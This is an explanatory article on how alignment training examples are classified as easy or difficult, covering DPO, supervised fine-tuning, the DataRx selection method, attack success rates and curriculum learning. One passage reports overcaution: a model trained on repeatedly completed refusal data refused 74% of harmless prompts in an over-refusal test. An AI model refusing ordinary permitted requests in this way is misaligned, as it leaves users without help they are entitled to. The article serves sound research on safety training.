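# How alignment training examples are classified as easy or difficult, and what the classification assumes

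## What makes an alignment example easy or difficult

In alignment training, developers teach a language model to answer in ways that people judge safe and helpful. This follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text fluently, but nothing in its training so far favours a refusal over a harmful answer. Developers then train it further on much smaller sets of examples that show the behaviour they want.

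One widely used set of human comparisons holds 385,000 examples, according to *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025). Training on all of it costs money, and many of the examples may be redundant or wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pick the examples worth using, and a popular one is to sort them into easy and difficult and train on one group. Researchers disagree about which group to keep, partly because "difficult" has several meanings in this literature.

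### Two kinds of training example

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with reference responses, the answers it should learn to give. In an invented example, the prompt reads "A courier left my neighbour's parcel at my door. How can I open it and reseal it so that she never notices?" The reference response reads "I can't help with opening someone else's post, but I can help you write her a note to say that you have it." Training raises the probability that the model assigns to this response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the negative logarithm of each token's probability, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, averaged over the response. This loss does not include the model's own answer to the prompt, its native response,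 which might already be a polite refusal or might explain how to reseal the parcel.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a judge, either a person or another language model, preferred. For the parcel prompt, the chosen answer could be the refusal above and the rejected answer could begin "Warm the tape with a hairdryer". The pair shows only that the judge preferred one answer to the other, so even the chosen answer may be mediocre.

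Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is one of the most common ways to train on such pairs. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without the separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

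$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

and the full loss is the average over all pairs. Here $a$ is the chosen answer and $b$ the rejected one. The probability that the model in training gives to an answer, once it has read the prompt, is $p$. The probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same answer is $q$, and the reference is usually a copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

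Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, defined as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The name comes from the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. They then show that if $p$ belongs to a model that maximises reward while staying near the reference, the reward of any answer $y$ is $R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + \beta \log Z$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the two rewards.

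Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training then makes the chosen answer ten times more probable and the rejected answer ten times less probable. The implicit rewards become +0.23 and −0.23, the gap between them is 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because its gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative gap, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.39. If the two probabilities had moved the wrong way by the same amounts, the weight would have risen to 0.61. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly, even before any data selection.

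An implicit reward measures how far training has moved an answer's probability, so every answer starts at zero, even a good one that the starting model would already have given.

### Three meanings of difficulty

In the most direct sense, a prompt is difficult if the model fails on it. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines difficulty as one minus the probability that the current model's answer passes a check. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling several answers and counting how many pass. If seven of ten sampled answers to the parcel prompt are acceptable, its estimated difficulty is 0.3. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, use a coarser version for safety data, in which a harmful prompt is easy if the model already refuses it and hard if the model's answer is unsafe.

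Difficulty in this sense depends on the model tested. Zhang and colleagues tested three chat models on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of harmful requests, before any further training. The attack success rate, the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer, was 65.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, 12.75% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of these requests would therefore count as hard for Mistral, while about nine in ten would count as easy for Qwen.

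Different models tend to find the same prompts difficult. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored each of some 61,000 general prompts by the average reward of ten answers sampled from the model, and treated prompts with low averages as difficult. The rankings for two models had a rank correlation of about 0.68, and more than 9,000 prompts fell into the most difficult quarter for both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. A split made with one model is therefore a fair first guess for another, at least for general prompts, but it may be wrong about any particular prompt. The study did not test refusals of harmful requests separately.

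"Difficult" can also describe a pair whose two answers are hard to tell apart. Pang and colleagues measure this by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's, using the ratings that came with the dataset. In the two datasets they examined, about half of the pairs differ by less than one point. Qi and colleagues instead use the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. That gap is zero for every pair if the model has not yet moved from its reference, so they need a model that has already had preference training, along with its earlier checkpoint. These are typically not the model they go on to train, so a "difficult" pair is usually one that a different model separates weakly.

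In the remaining sense, an example is difficult if the model learns it late in training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) record the training step after which a model reliably separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. They use the loss on held-out pairs as a proxy that takes less compute.

A single example can be easy by one of these measures and difficult by another. If the starting model refuses the parcel request every time, the prompt is easy, but the pair may be two refusals that are close together, one slightly warmer than the other. If the model readily explains about the hairdryer, the prompt is difficult for that model. Yet when its answer is paired with a plain refusal, any judge could tell the two apart, and training may well separate them early.

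Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) found the same confusion on a larger scale in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, which surveyed 107 training strategies from 90 papers on language processing. They call the difficulty measures in those papers "not interchangeable". The measures differ in whose difficulty they capture and in the information they require. Some, such as rating margins, are fixed before training, while others, such as success rates, change with the model. When a measure changes with the model, the average difficulty of the training examples may rise or fall because of the selection rule or because the model has improved, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

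### What "base model" refers to

If difficulty depends on the model tested, it matters which model that was, but papers use inconsistent terms for it. "Base model" often means a pretrained model, yet Zhang and colleagues use "Base" to label the attack success rate of chat models that have already had safety training. Pang and colleagues name LLaMA-3-8B as a base model but start their preference training from a version already fine-tuned on 200,000 conversations. "Pre-trained" is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues use it for models that have been through supervised fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues write of a "pre-trained model that has already undergone preference alignment". The neutral term is "starting model", meaning the model before the training in question.

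When a starting model already responds safely to a prompt, the explanation depends on whether it is a pretrained model or a chat model. A pretrained model's safe answer must have come from patterns in ordinary text or from the way the tester framed the request. A chat model's safe answer most likely came from earlier safety training, perhaps on very similar prompts. For a chat model, the "easy" label therefore mostly reflects what a previous developer covered, and is little evidence of what the model would have done without that training. All three models in Zhang and colleagues' test are chat models, so their easy examples are prompts that earlier alignment already handles.

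### Where the idea comes from

Sorting examples by difficulty is much older than alignment training. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea of starting small back at least to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on simple grammars. In one experiment, a neural network learned to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when the first half of training used only squares, circles and equilateral triangles and the second half used the full variety of shapes. Training on the simple shapes alone gave poor results, so the benefit came from the order, and the harder images were still necessary. Bengio and colleagues also suggested that examples on the wrong side of the ideal boundary "confuse the learner". In a separate toy problem, dropping these examples cut the error from 17.1% to 16.3%.

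Image recognition also had the opposite tradition of favoring hard examples. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces it to face detection in the mid-1990s, where researchers repeatedly added to the training set the background patches that their detector had mistaken for faces. They did this because some detectors processed 100,000 background patches for every real object, and nearly all of those patches were trivial to classify. The paper's own method computes the loss on every candidate region of an image and trains on the regions where it is highest. With one network, this raised average precision by 2.4 points over the usual sampling rules.

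Later studies tracked how a model's predictions for each example changed during training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network got an example right and later got it wrong. Some examples were never forgotten, and a network could perform as well without a significant fraction of the training set. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used such records to map whole datasets. For each example, they computed the average probability the model gave the correct label during training and how much that probability fluctuated. They called an example easy to learn if the probability was high and steady, hard to learn if it was low and steady, and ambiguous if it fluctuated a lot.

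On a commonsense reasoning task, training on only the most ambiguous third of the examples gave 87.6% accuracy on a separately built test set, compared with 86.0% for the full training set and 83.9% for the third on which the model was most confident. But training failed altogether on small sets containing only the most ambiguous examples. Replacing a few of them with easy examples made training succeed again. The hard-to-learn examples were often mislabeled.

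That last finding partly reconciles the two traditions, since difficult examples can teach something that easy ones cannot if their labels are correct, but teach errors if their labels are wrong. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) offer some support in *When Do Curricula Work?*. They trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and found that similar networks learn the images in much the same order. Presenting easy images first barely helped in ordinary training, but it did help when they corrupted the labels or shortened training.

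How much of this carries over to alignment is uncertain. An image of a triangle has one correct label, but the parcel prompt has many acceptable answers, and a model can give the reference response a low probability while answering well in other words. A preference pair has something closer to a single correct label, because the model either ranks the two answers as the judge did or does not. That label is only as reliable as the judge, but it allows Gao and colleagues to adapt the measure of learning order that Wu and colleagues used for images.

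### Which examples to use

Researchers currently take three positions on alignment data. Zhang and colleagues argue for training on the prompts that the starting model answers unsafely, because the others mainly repeat what it already does. Gao and colleagues argue for leaving out the most difficult preference pairs, which they believe exceed the model's capacity. Pang and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not determine whether a pair is useful, because the same difficult pair can harm the model under one training loss and improve it under another.

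## The case for training on what the model gets wrong

Suppose a developer has the budget for a hundred safety examples, and the starting model already refuses sixty of the prompts. Those sixty examples demonstrate answers the model would have given anyway. The case for difficult examples is that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on examples like the other forty, which demonstrate something the model does not yet do.

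The loss in supervised fine-tuning gives this argument some support. For each token of the reference response, the gradient pushes up the model's raw score for that token by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02. If it was about to comply and gives that word only 0.10, the push is 0.90, or 45 times as large. Training on an example the model has mastered therefore changes it very little. But a model can also give a low probability to a response when it has already learned the behavior. A model that always refuses with "I can't help with that" may give a low probability to a refusal that opens "I'm sorry", and training on that refusal mostly teaches it new wording.

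Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) made the same argument about training data in general in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*. They object to curricula that favour easy examples, because a model needs no further training on examples it has already learnt. They also object to methods that pick the examples with the highest loss, because many of those are noisy or have little to do with the task. Much of this second objection may not apply to harmful requests. When a prompt plainly asks for help with a crime, a refusal is nearly always an acceptable answer, so a developer can be fairly sure that a difficult example is also correct.

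### Easy and hard prompts with the same refusal

The most direct evidence comes from DataRx, a selection method that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026. They study cases where developers fine-tune a chat model for an ordinary task and unintentionally weaken its earlier safety training. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, code and translation into Chinese. They tried two learning rates, which set the size of each update. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy on the task but did much more damage to safety. Developers who tune for accuracy will therefore tend to choose the more damaging rate.

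One remedy is to mix some safety examples into the task data. When Zhang and colleagues drew those examples at random from three public datasets, the effect varied across combinations of model, task and dataset. Some models became much safer, while others improved little or became less safe. They suspected that the useful examples were the ones that supplied something the model lacked.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues sorted harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, into easy and hard according to each model's own answers. They then replaced every reference response with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and fine-tuned each model on one group or the other. All three models had a lower attack success rate when fine-tuned on hard examples than on easy ones. They published this result as a chart without printed values and do not report how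 many examples each group contained.

Using the same refusal for both groups rules out the possibility that the hard examples came with better answers. But the hard and easy prompts probably differed in more than whether the model had failed on them. Prompts that a model fails to refuse may be more indirect than the ones it refuses, or may concern other subjects. The experiment also had no mixed group, so it doesn't show whether hard examples work better than an ordinary sample of harmful prompts or only better than easy ones.

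### A graded score from hidden states

With only two groups, a half-hearted warning and a full set of instructions either count as the same failure or fall on opposite sides of a sharp line. Zhang and colleagues wanted a graded measure and built it from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

They start with 200 anchor examples from another public dataset, all harmful requests, 100 paired with a refusal and 100 with a compliant answer. They run each example through the model and, at every layer, record the hidden state of the final token, which marks the end of the response. At layer $l$, the average over the 100 refusals is the refusal centre $r_l$, and the average over the 100 compliant answers is the compliance centre $c_l$.

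Any other prompt and response, written $d$, then receives a score at each layer:

$$s_l(d) = \cos\big(h_l(d), r_l\big) - \cos\big(h_l(d), c_l\big)$$

Here $h_l(d)$ is the hidden state of the final token, and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The score is positive if the example lies closer in direction to the refusals than to the compliant answers. Its mean over all $L$ layers is the overall refusal score:

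$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s_l(d)$$

Other researchers have often taken this kind of measurement from a single layer. Zhang and colleagues average across layers because the best layer varies between models and testing methods, and because the signal may not be confined to one layer.

The last step subtracts the native response's score from the reference response's score for the same prompt $x$:

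$$\text{score}(x) = R(x, \text{reference}) - R(x, \text{native})$$

The numbers in this example are invented. For the prompt about resealing a neighbour's parcel, the reference refusal has an average cosine of 0.80 with the refusal centres and 0.68 with the compliance centres, so its refusal score is 0.12. The model's own answer explains how to use a hairdryer. Its averages are 0.70 and 0.79, so its refusal score is −0.09. The example's score is the first refusal score minus the second, which is 0.21. If the model's own answer had been a refusal with a refusal score of 0.13, the example would have scored −0.01 and ranked far lower. DataRx ranks all candidates by this score and keeps as many from the top as the budget allows.

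The ranking is specific to one model, so a developer has to repeat it for each new model. This requires generating an answer for every candidate, but no judge has to label the answers. The difference grows when the native response is more compliant and also when the reference response is a clearer refusal, so either can move an example to the top, though only the first is related to the model's failures.

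### Results with one safety example per hundred

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples, so the 7,168 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, came with about 72. They trained for one pass through the data at the higher learning rate and used another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answers to three benchmarks of harmful requests. The figures below are averages over the three benchmarks and the seven tasks.

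Llama3-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 20.24% after task training alone. Adding random examples from BeaverTails, a large public dataset, raised the rate to 59.23%, while adding the same number of examples chosen by DataRx lowered it to 13.70%. Qwen2.5 followed the same pattern, with 19.06% for task data alone, 50.08% with random examples and 12.29% with DataRx. Mistral remained unsafe throughout, but DataRx lowered its rate from 78.75% to 62.43%, while random examples raised it to 88.31%. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points.

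Zhang and colleagues report two different sets of Llama3 figures for DataRx and don't explain the difference. The main table gives 13.70% with BeaverTails, but a later table repeats the comparison and gives 17.19%. With Aegis, the figures are 4.31% in the main table and 5.48% in the later one. The later table's averages match its own entries, so a single mistyped digit is unlikely to be the cause. DataRx beats random selection on either set of figures, but with BeaverTails its advantage over adding no safety data shrinks from about 6.5 points in the main table to 3 in the later one.

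The comparison with random selection also looks more dramatic than it should, because the random examples nearly tripled Llama3's attack success rate, which safety data should not do. BeaverTails includes answers that its own labels mark as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples but do not report whether they removed the unsafe answers before sampling at random. DataRx selects only from harmful requests paired with refusals. Much of the gap between 59.23% and 13.70% could therefore come from this filter rather than from choosing examples the model gets wrong.

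### What the example shows

The filter comes from Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, who sort safety examples by what each one demonstrates and never ask whether the model fails on it. An automatic classifier labels the request as harmful or safe and the response as a refusal or an answer, which gives four types:

- a refusal of a harmful request, such as a request for steps to steal from Starbucks;
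- a safe but helpful answer to a request that the classifier considers harmful, such as one to research religions whose customs others find intolerable;
- a needless refusal of a safe request;
- an ordinary answer to a safe request, such as one about cooking.

An example's type does not depend on which model a developer trains. If refusals of harmful requests turn out to be the most useful type, a developer can pick them out without running the model.

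Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of a single type to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mix. They repeated this with ten random draws. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most, and helpfulness hardly changed. They, too, report the values only in a chart.

Two ways to choose among the refusals are stratified sampling, which takes equal numbers from each category of harm, and prototypical sampling, which represents each example as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, averages these lists within a category and takes the examples closest to the average. On a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm), the model scored 2.37 without any safety data and 1.48 with 150 random safety examples. Taking equal numbers from each category lowered the score to 1.32, and also restricting the choice to refusals lowered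 it to 1.19. On SALAD-Bench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 27.39% with 150 random examples and 20.39% with 150 balanced refusals. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 7.12% for random selection and 6.25% for balanced refusals, with overlapping margins of error. Careful selection therefore made a clear difference with 150 examples but a much smaller one with 1,000.

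These gains did not depend on knowing what the model gets wrong. Pham and colleagues tentatively suggest that refusals give a clear and direct signal, which would help even on prompts the model already handles. They say they have not verified this mechanism.

One of their checks is ambiguous on this point. They took harmful requests from BeaverTails whose recorded answers were unsafe, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite those answers as refusals. Training on the rewritten examples gave lower attack success rates than training on randomly drawn safe pairs, at every sample size. But each of these requests had already drawn an unsafe answer, so the comparison may have changed the difficulty of the prompts as well as the type of response. The result therefore gives some support to both explanations.

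### How much the model's failures add

Zhang and colleagues included both refusal-only methods among their baselines, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the average attack success rates (in per cent) from their main results. "Balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' stratified method with refusals only.

| Safety data | Starting model | Task data only | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
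|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails | Llama3 | 20.24 | 59.23 | 27.89 | 13.70 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 | 19.06 | 50.08 | 22.65 | 12.29 |
| BeaverTails | Mistral | 78.75 | 88.31 | 71.72 | 62.43 |
| Aegis | Llama3 | 20.24 | 7.50 | 6.04 | 4.31 |
| Aegis | Qwen2.5 | 19.06 | 13.77 | 5.65 | 4.64 |
| Aegis | Mistral | 78.75 | 37.77 | 32.90 | 29.96 |

For Llama3 with BeaverTails, DataRx improves on random selection by about 46 points, but balanced refusals alone improve on it by 31. DataRx's lead over balanced refusals, about 14 points, is a better estimate of what it adds. That lead is 10 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Mistral. With Aegis, where random examples already work fairly well, it is only 1 to 3 points. For Qwen2.5, balanced refusals from Aegis did better than DataRx after training on competition mathematics (1.57% against 3.59%) and on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning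 (0.79% against 1.73%). Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, so a lead of a point or two may not mean much.

Even the 14 points probably overstate the value of finding the model's failures. Balanced refusals from BeaverTails left Llama3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than task data alone, which is hard to explain if all those examples were sound refusals. Perhaps the classifier accepted some poor ones. DataRx also ranks examples by the refusal score of the reference response, which would tend to move poor refusals down the ranking, so part of its lead could come from cleaner references.

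The ablation, which tests the method with one component removed, is more informative. Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidates once by the reference response's refusal score alone and once by the full difference, and used the top 100 examples each time. Including the native response lowered Llama3's average attack success rate from 3.36% to 0.67% with Aegis and from 6.74% to 3.22% with BeaverTails. Qwen2.5's average fell from 2.26% to 0.95% with Aegis and from 2.53% to 1.63% with BeaverTails. Mistral's fell from 4.67% to 1.76% with Aegis, but only from 45.36% to 40.22% with BeaverTails. On individual benchmarks, the full difference gave a lower rate in 14 of 18 comparisons, the same rate in two and a higher rate in two.

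This is the best evidence in the paper that the model's own behaviour matters, since only the ranking rule changed, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zhang and colleagues do not name the task data, if any, that accompanied the 100 examples, and the averages for the full score match none of the single-task results in their main tables. Second, the simpler ranking may not be a neutral baseline. The hidden state at the end of a response also reflects the prompt, so a prompt that strongly suggests refusal could raise the scores of both the reference and native responses. Ranking by the reference alone might then favour prompts that the model already refuses. In that case the ablation, like the original split, compares hard examples with unusually easy ones. Adding 100 randomly chosen refusals would have shown how much of the gain remains against an ordinary sample.

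Length is a further complication, because the examples at the top of the DataRx ranking mostly have fairly short responses. A baseline that chose the longest responses did very badly, leaving Llama3 at 53.74% with Aegis. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response. If training averages the loss over a response, the first five tokens carry a quarter of the weight in a refusal of 20 tokens, but only one fortieth in a response of 200. A short refusal may therefore train the model more efficiently, even when the prompt is not especially difficult.

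Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. Training on the highest-ranked examples generally shifted these states further than training on the lowest-ranked ones. This fits the idea that models learn more from difficult examples, although a large shift could be harmful as well as helpful.

Adding more safety data did not always help either. In tests with GSM8K, larger shares of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. With Aegis, a few examples produced most of the improvement, and raising the share further sometimes increased the attack success rate again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the chosen examples covered too few kinds of harm. DataRx scores each example separately and has no rule to ensure variety. If a model fails on fifty versions of one request, all fifty could rank at the top, whereas the stratified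 method would spread the same number of examples over many categories.

### Correcting consistent failures

Zhang and colleagues took their hypothesis from UnsafeChain, a dataset that Tomar, Nakov and Wang published in 2025 to make reasoning models safer. According to Zhang and colleagues, UnsafeChain keeps the prompts that consistently lead to unsafe responses and corrects those responses, so that the model trains on a safe version of an answer it got wrong. *SafeChain* (2025) does nearly the opposite, keeping a prompt only if all five responses generated for it are safe.

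The word "consistently" matters because a single response is weak evidence about a prompt. Suppose a model answers a request unsafely half the time. After one attempt, the request is equally likely to count as easy or hard. The chance of five unsafe responses in a row is about 3%, so a rule that requires all five to be unsafe would almost always exclude the request and keep prompts on which the model fails much more reliably. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further by using the harmful rate itself.

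UnsafeChain and SafeChain differ in their responses as well as their prompts. UnsafeChain's responses are corrections, while SafeChain's were safe from the outset. Comparing the two datasets therefore cannot isolate the effect of difficulty, as using a fixed refusal can.

The argument also depends on correcting the failures. A failure shows what the model still needs to learn, but the failed answer is the wrong thing to learn from. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) by collecting an agent's failed runs and training on repaired versions. One of its baselines trains directly on the unrepaired runs, which the paper predicts will reinforce the bad actions.

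Difficult prompts can be hard to correct automatically, and some procedures drop them unintentionally. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) examines a common method in which the model writes its own reference responses. Researchers instruct the model to refuse each harmful prompt, use a classifier to check the response, and discard the prompt if there is no acceptable refusal. With one attempt per prompt, this method discarded 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%, from a set of requests for political manipulation. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that these may be the hardest examples, since the model failed to refuse them even when told to.

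López-Ávila and colleagues tried two ways to fill in the missing refusals. One attaches a general refusal, written for some other prompt, to each prompt that failed. The other retries each failed prompt with progressively stronger instructions, which left only 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without a refusal. If the case for difficult examples is right, a model trained on the completed data should be clearly safer than one trained on what was left after a single attempt. They do not claim a final ranking of the methods, so their work shows that the hardest prompts can go missing, but not yet how much including them helps. After four passes, the model trained on the data completed by repeated attempts also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in a standard test of over-refusal, compared with 2% before training.

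### Lessons the model can lose

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a model will keep refusing what it already refuses. This is doubtful in Zhang and colleagues' setting, because the task training that follows can erode refusals. A developer in that position has to protect old behaviour as well as add new behaviour, and training on examples the model already gets right might protect it.

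*GR-SAP* (2026) describes a method that generates safety examples from the model itself and mixes them with the task data, without access to the developer's original safety data. The method greatly reduced the loss of safety across several model families, and it could match training on the original data where that was available. Since the examples come from the model, many presumably repeat behaviour it already has. Repetition may not fully explain the result, because some weakly aligned models ended up safer than they started.

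Zhang and colleagues also tested DataRx on these generated examples. Llama3's attack success rate was 20.24% with task data alone, 11.99% with a random selection of examples, and 3.40% with DataRx's selection. Selecting with DataRx rather than at random lowered the rate from 9.97% to 4.73% for Qwen2.5 and from 53.67% to 50.33% for Mistral. So examples chosen without regard to difficulty helped, but choosing those with the largest gaps helped more.

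Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, studied which safe responses a model loses during later fine-tuning. They gave a model safety training, then fine-tuned it on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data and periodically checked its responses to the original safety prompts. They called an example vulnerable if the response was safe at first and became harmful at one or more of these checks. The model therefore got every vulnerable example right before the fine-tuning, so all of them would count as easy under DataRx's two-way split.

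The same examples tended to be vulnerable whatever the later fine-tuning task was. A grouping made with a Llama model also proved useful for training Qwen2.5. This suggests a developer could find many of the vulnerable examples in advance by doing a trial run on other data.

Chen and colleagues then varied the examples used in the original safety training and fine-tuned each resulting model on a task with 10% harmful data. The final model gave harmful responses to 29.26% of unseen harmful instructions when the safety training used only vulnerable examples, and to 33.98% when it used only the other examples. Their full method, which draws on both groups and shifts towards whichever the model is currently handling worse, lowered the figure to 20.00%. Some of that improvement comes from another part of the method, which disturbs the model's weights during training to make the safety training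 more robust, but without the two groups the figure was 26.42%.

These results support targeting a model's weaknesses, since the vulnerable examples helped more than the rest. But they count against using only those examples, and they cast doubt on how DataRx finds the weaknesses. DataRx collects the model's native response before the task training starts. At that point, a secure refusal can look the same as one that will vanish a few hundred updates later, and DataRx would rank both at the bottom.

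## The case for leaving out the most difficult examples

One preference pair that Gao and colleagues examined asks for a Filipino translation of a Japanese sentence. Only the chosen answer translates it. A model with little ability in Filipino cannot identify why that answer is better, but DPO still trains the model to favour it. The model may do so by memorising the pair or by relying on an irrelevant difference, such as length, and either could make its answers to other prompts worse. Because DPO gives extra weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly, such a pair continues to influence training strongly.

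Developers already try to remove examples with wrong labels or little agreement among annotators. Gao and colleagues object that this treats every correctly labelled example as good for every model. They argue that an example beyond a model's capacity can hinder alignment even if its label is correct. An example that confuses a small model may still be useful to a larger one, and examples a model has already mastered may teach it little, so the advice is to match the data to the model rather than to prefer easy data everywhere.

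### The order in which models learn preference pairs

To test this, they needed a measure of difficulty that did not rest on anyone's opinion of what is difficult. They started from the order in which models learn. Let $g_t$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer after $t$ training steps. The learned step of a pair is the earliest step after which this gap stays above 0.4:

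$$\text{learned step} = \min\{\,s : g_t > 0.4 \text{ for all } t > s\,\}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.4 means a judge has about a 60% chance of preferring the chosen answer, so the threshold requires a modest but lasting preference. Gao and colleagues compute the learned step only for pairs that the model does not train on, since a pair could otherwise look easy just because it came early in the training data.

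They followed 300 such pairs through 40 training runs, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten different subsets of training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run. Some pairs therefore seem to be harder than others for models of this kind, whatever data the models train on.

Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which takes too much computation for a whole dataset, so Gao and colleagues use the validation loss instead. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train one model on each half with DPO, and use each model to compute the ordinary DPO loss of every pair in the half it has not seen. They repeat this for three random splits, which produces six trained "reference models", distinct from the frozen reference model inside DPO. A pair's validation loss is the average of its three losses under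 the models that did not train on it. For each of the four models, the average validation loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learned step.

A validation loss of about 0.69 means the reference model gives the two answers almost equal implicit rewards. A loss well above that means it gives the rejected answer a higher reward. The pairs ranked most difficult are therefore those where models trained on the rest of the data contradict the label, because either the model or the label is wrong.

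### Training with and without the difficult pairs

The main experiment used four models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on conversations: Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Gao and colleagues trained each of them on two preference datasets, the widely used UltraFeedback-binarized and the smaller, cleaner Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They compared three arrangements of the data:

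- all pairs in random order, which is standard DPO;
- all pairs in order from the lowest validation loss to the highest;
- only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla), in random order.

They then had each model answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, here the publicly available reward model ArmoRM, prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo.

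All four models did better on both datasets when trained on the easier pairs. When the pairs were ordered from easy to difficult, performance declined once training reached the difficult ones. Gao and colleagues report that difficult pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4%. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur also found that order mattered little when training on images. Poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the results, because the learning rate was the one that worked best for standard DPO.

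### Checks on other explanations

Difficult pairs might do harm for reasons unrelated to capacity. Gao and colleagues tested three such reasons, each with Mistral-7B and the Argilla data.

Wrong labels are the most obvious possible explanation, but when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped in the most difficult 40% of pairs, performance fell as before. If nearly all of those labels had been reversed, swapping them should have repaired most of the damage. If half of them were wrong, however, swapping them all would still leave half wrong. The result therefore rules out mostly reversed labels but is compatible with many errors.

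Their reading of individual pairs suggests that labelling errors are common among the most difficult examples. They print the three pairs with the highest validation loss and judge two of them to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does so, while the chosen answer adds a long description of the Pacific coast. In the other, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the chosen one is an effusive paragraph in the voice of an excited child. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is childish and full of giggling. A model that has learned from pairs like these to prefer the plain answer will confidently prefer "Yes" in the World Cup pair, contrary to the label, and a larger model would probably do the same. Six pairs are too few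 to show how common such labelling errors are.

Pairs nearer the middle of the ranking fit the capacity argument better. Around the 60% mark, where performance starts to decline, the printed examples have correct labels but require skills a small model may lack, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating from Japanese into Filipino.

A more selective test on UltraFeedback swapped the labels only for pairs that ArmoRM flagged as mislabelled. Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.5% to 13.1% and Llama 3's from 15.5% to 15.9%. These small gains suggest that correcting labels is no substitute for removing difficult pairs, although ArmoRM may have missed many of the errors.

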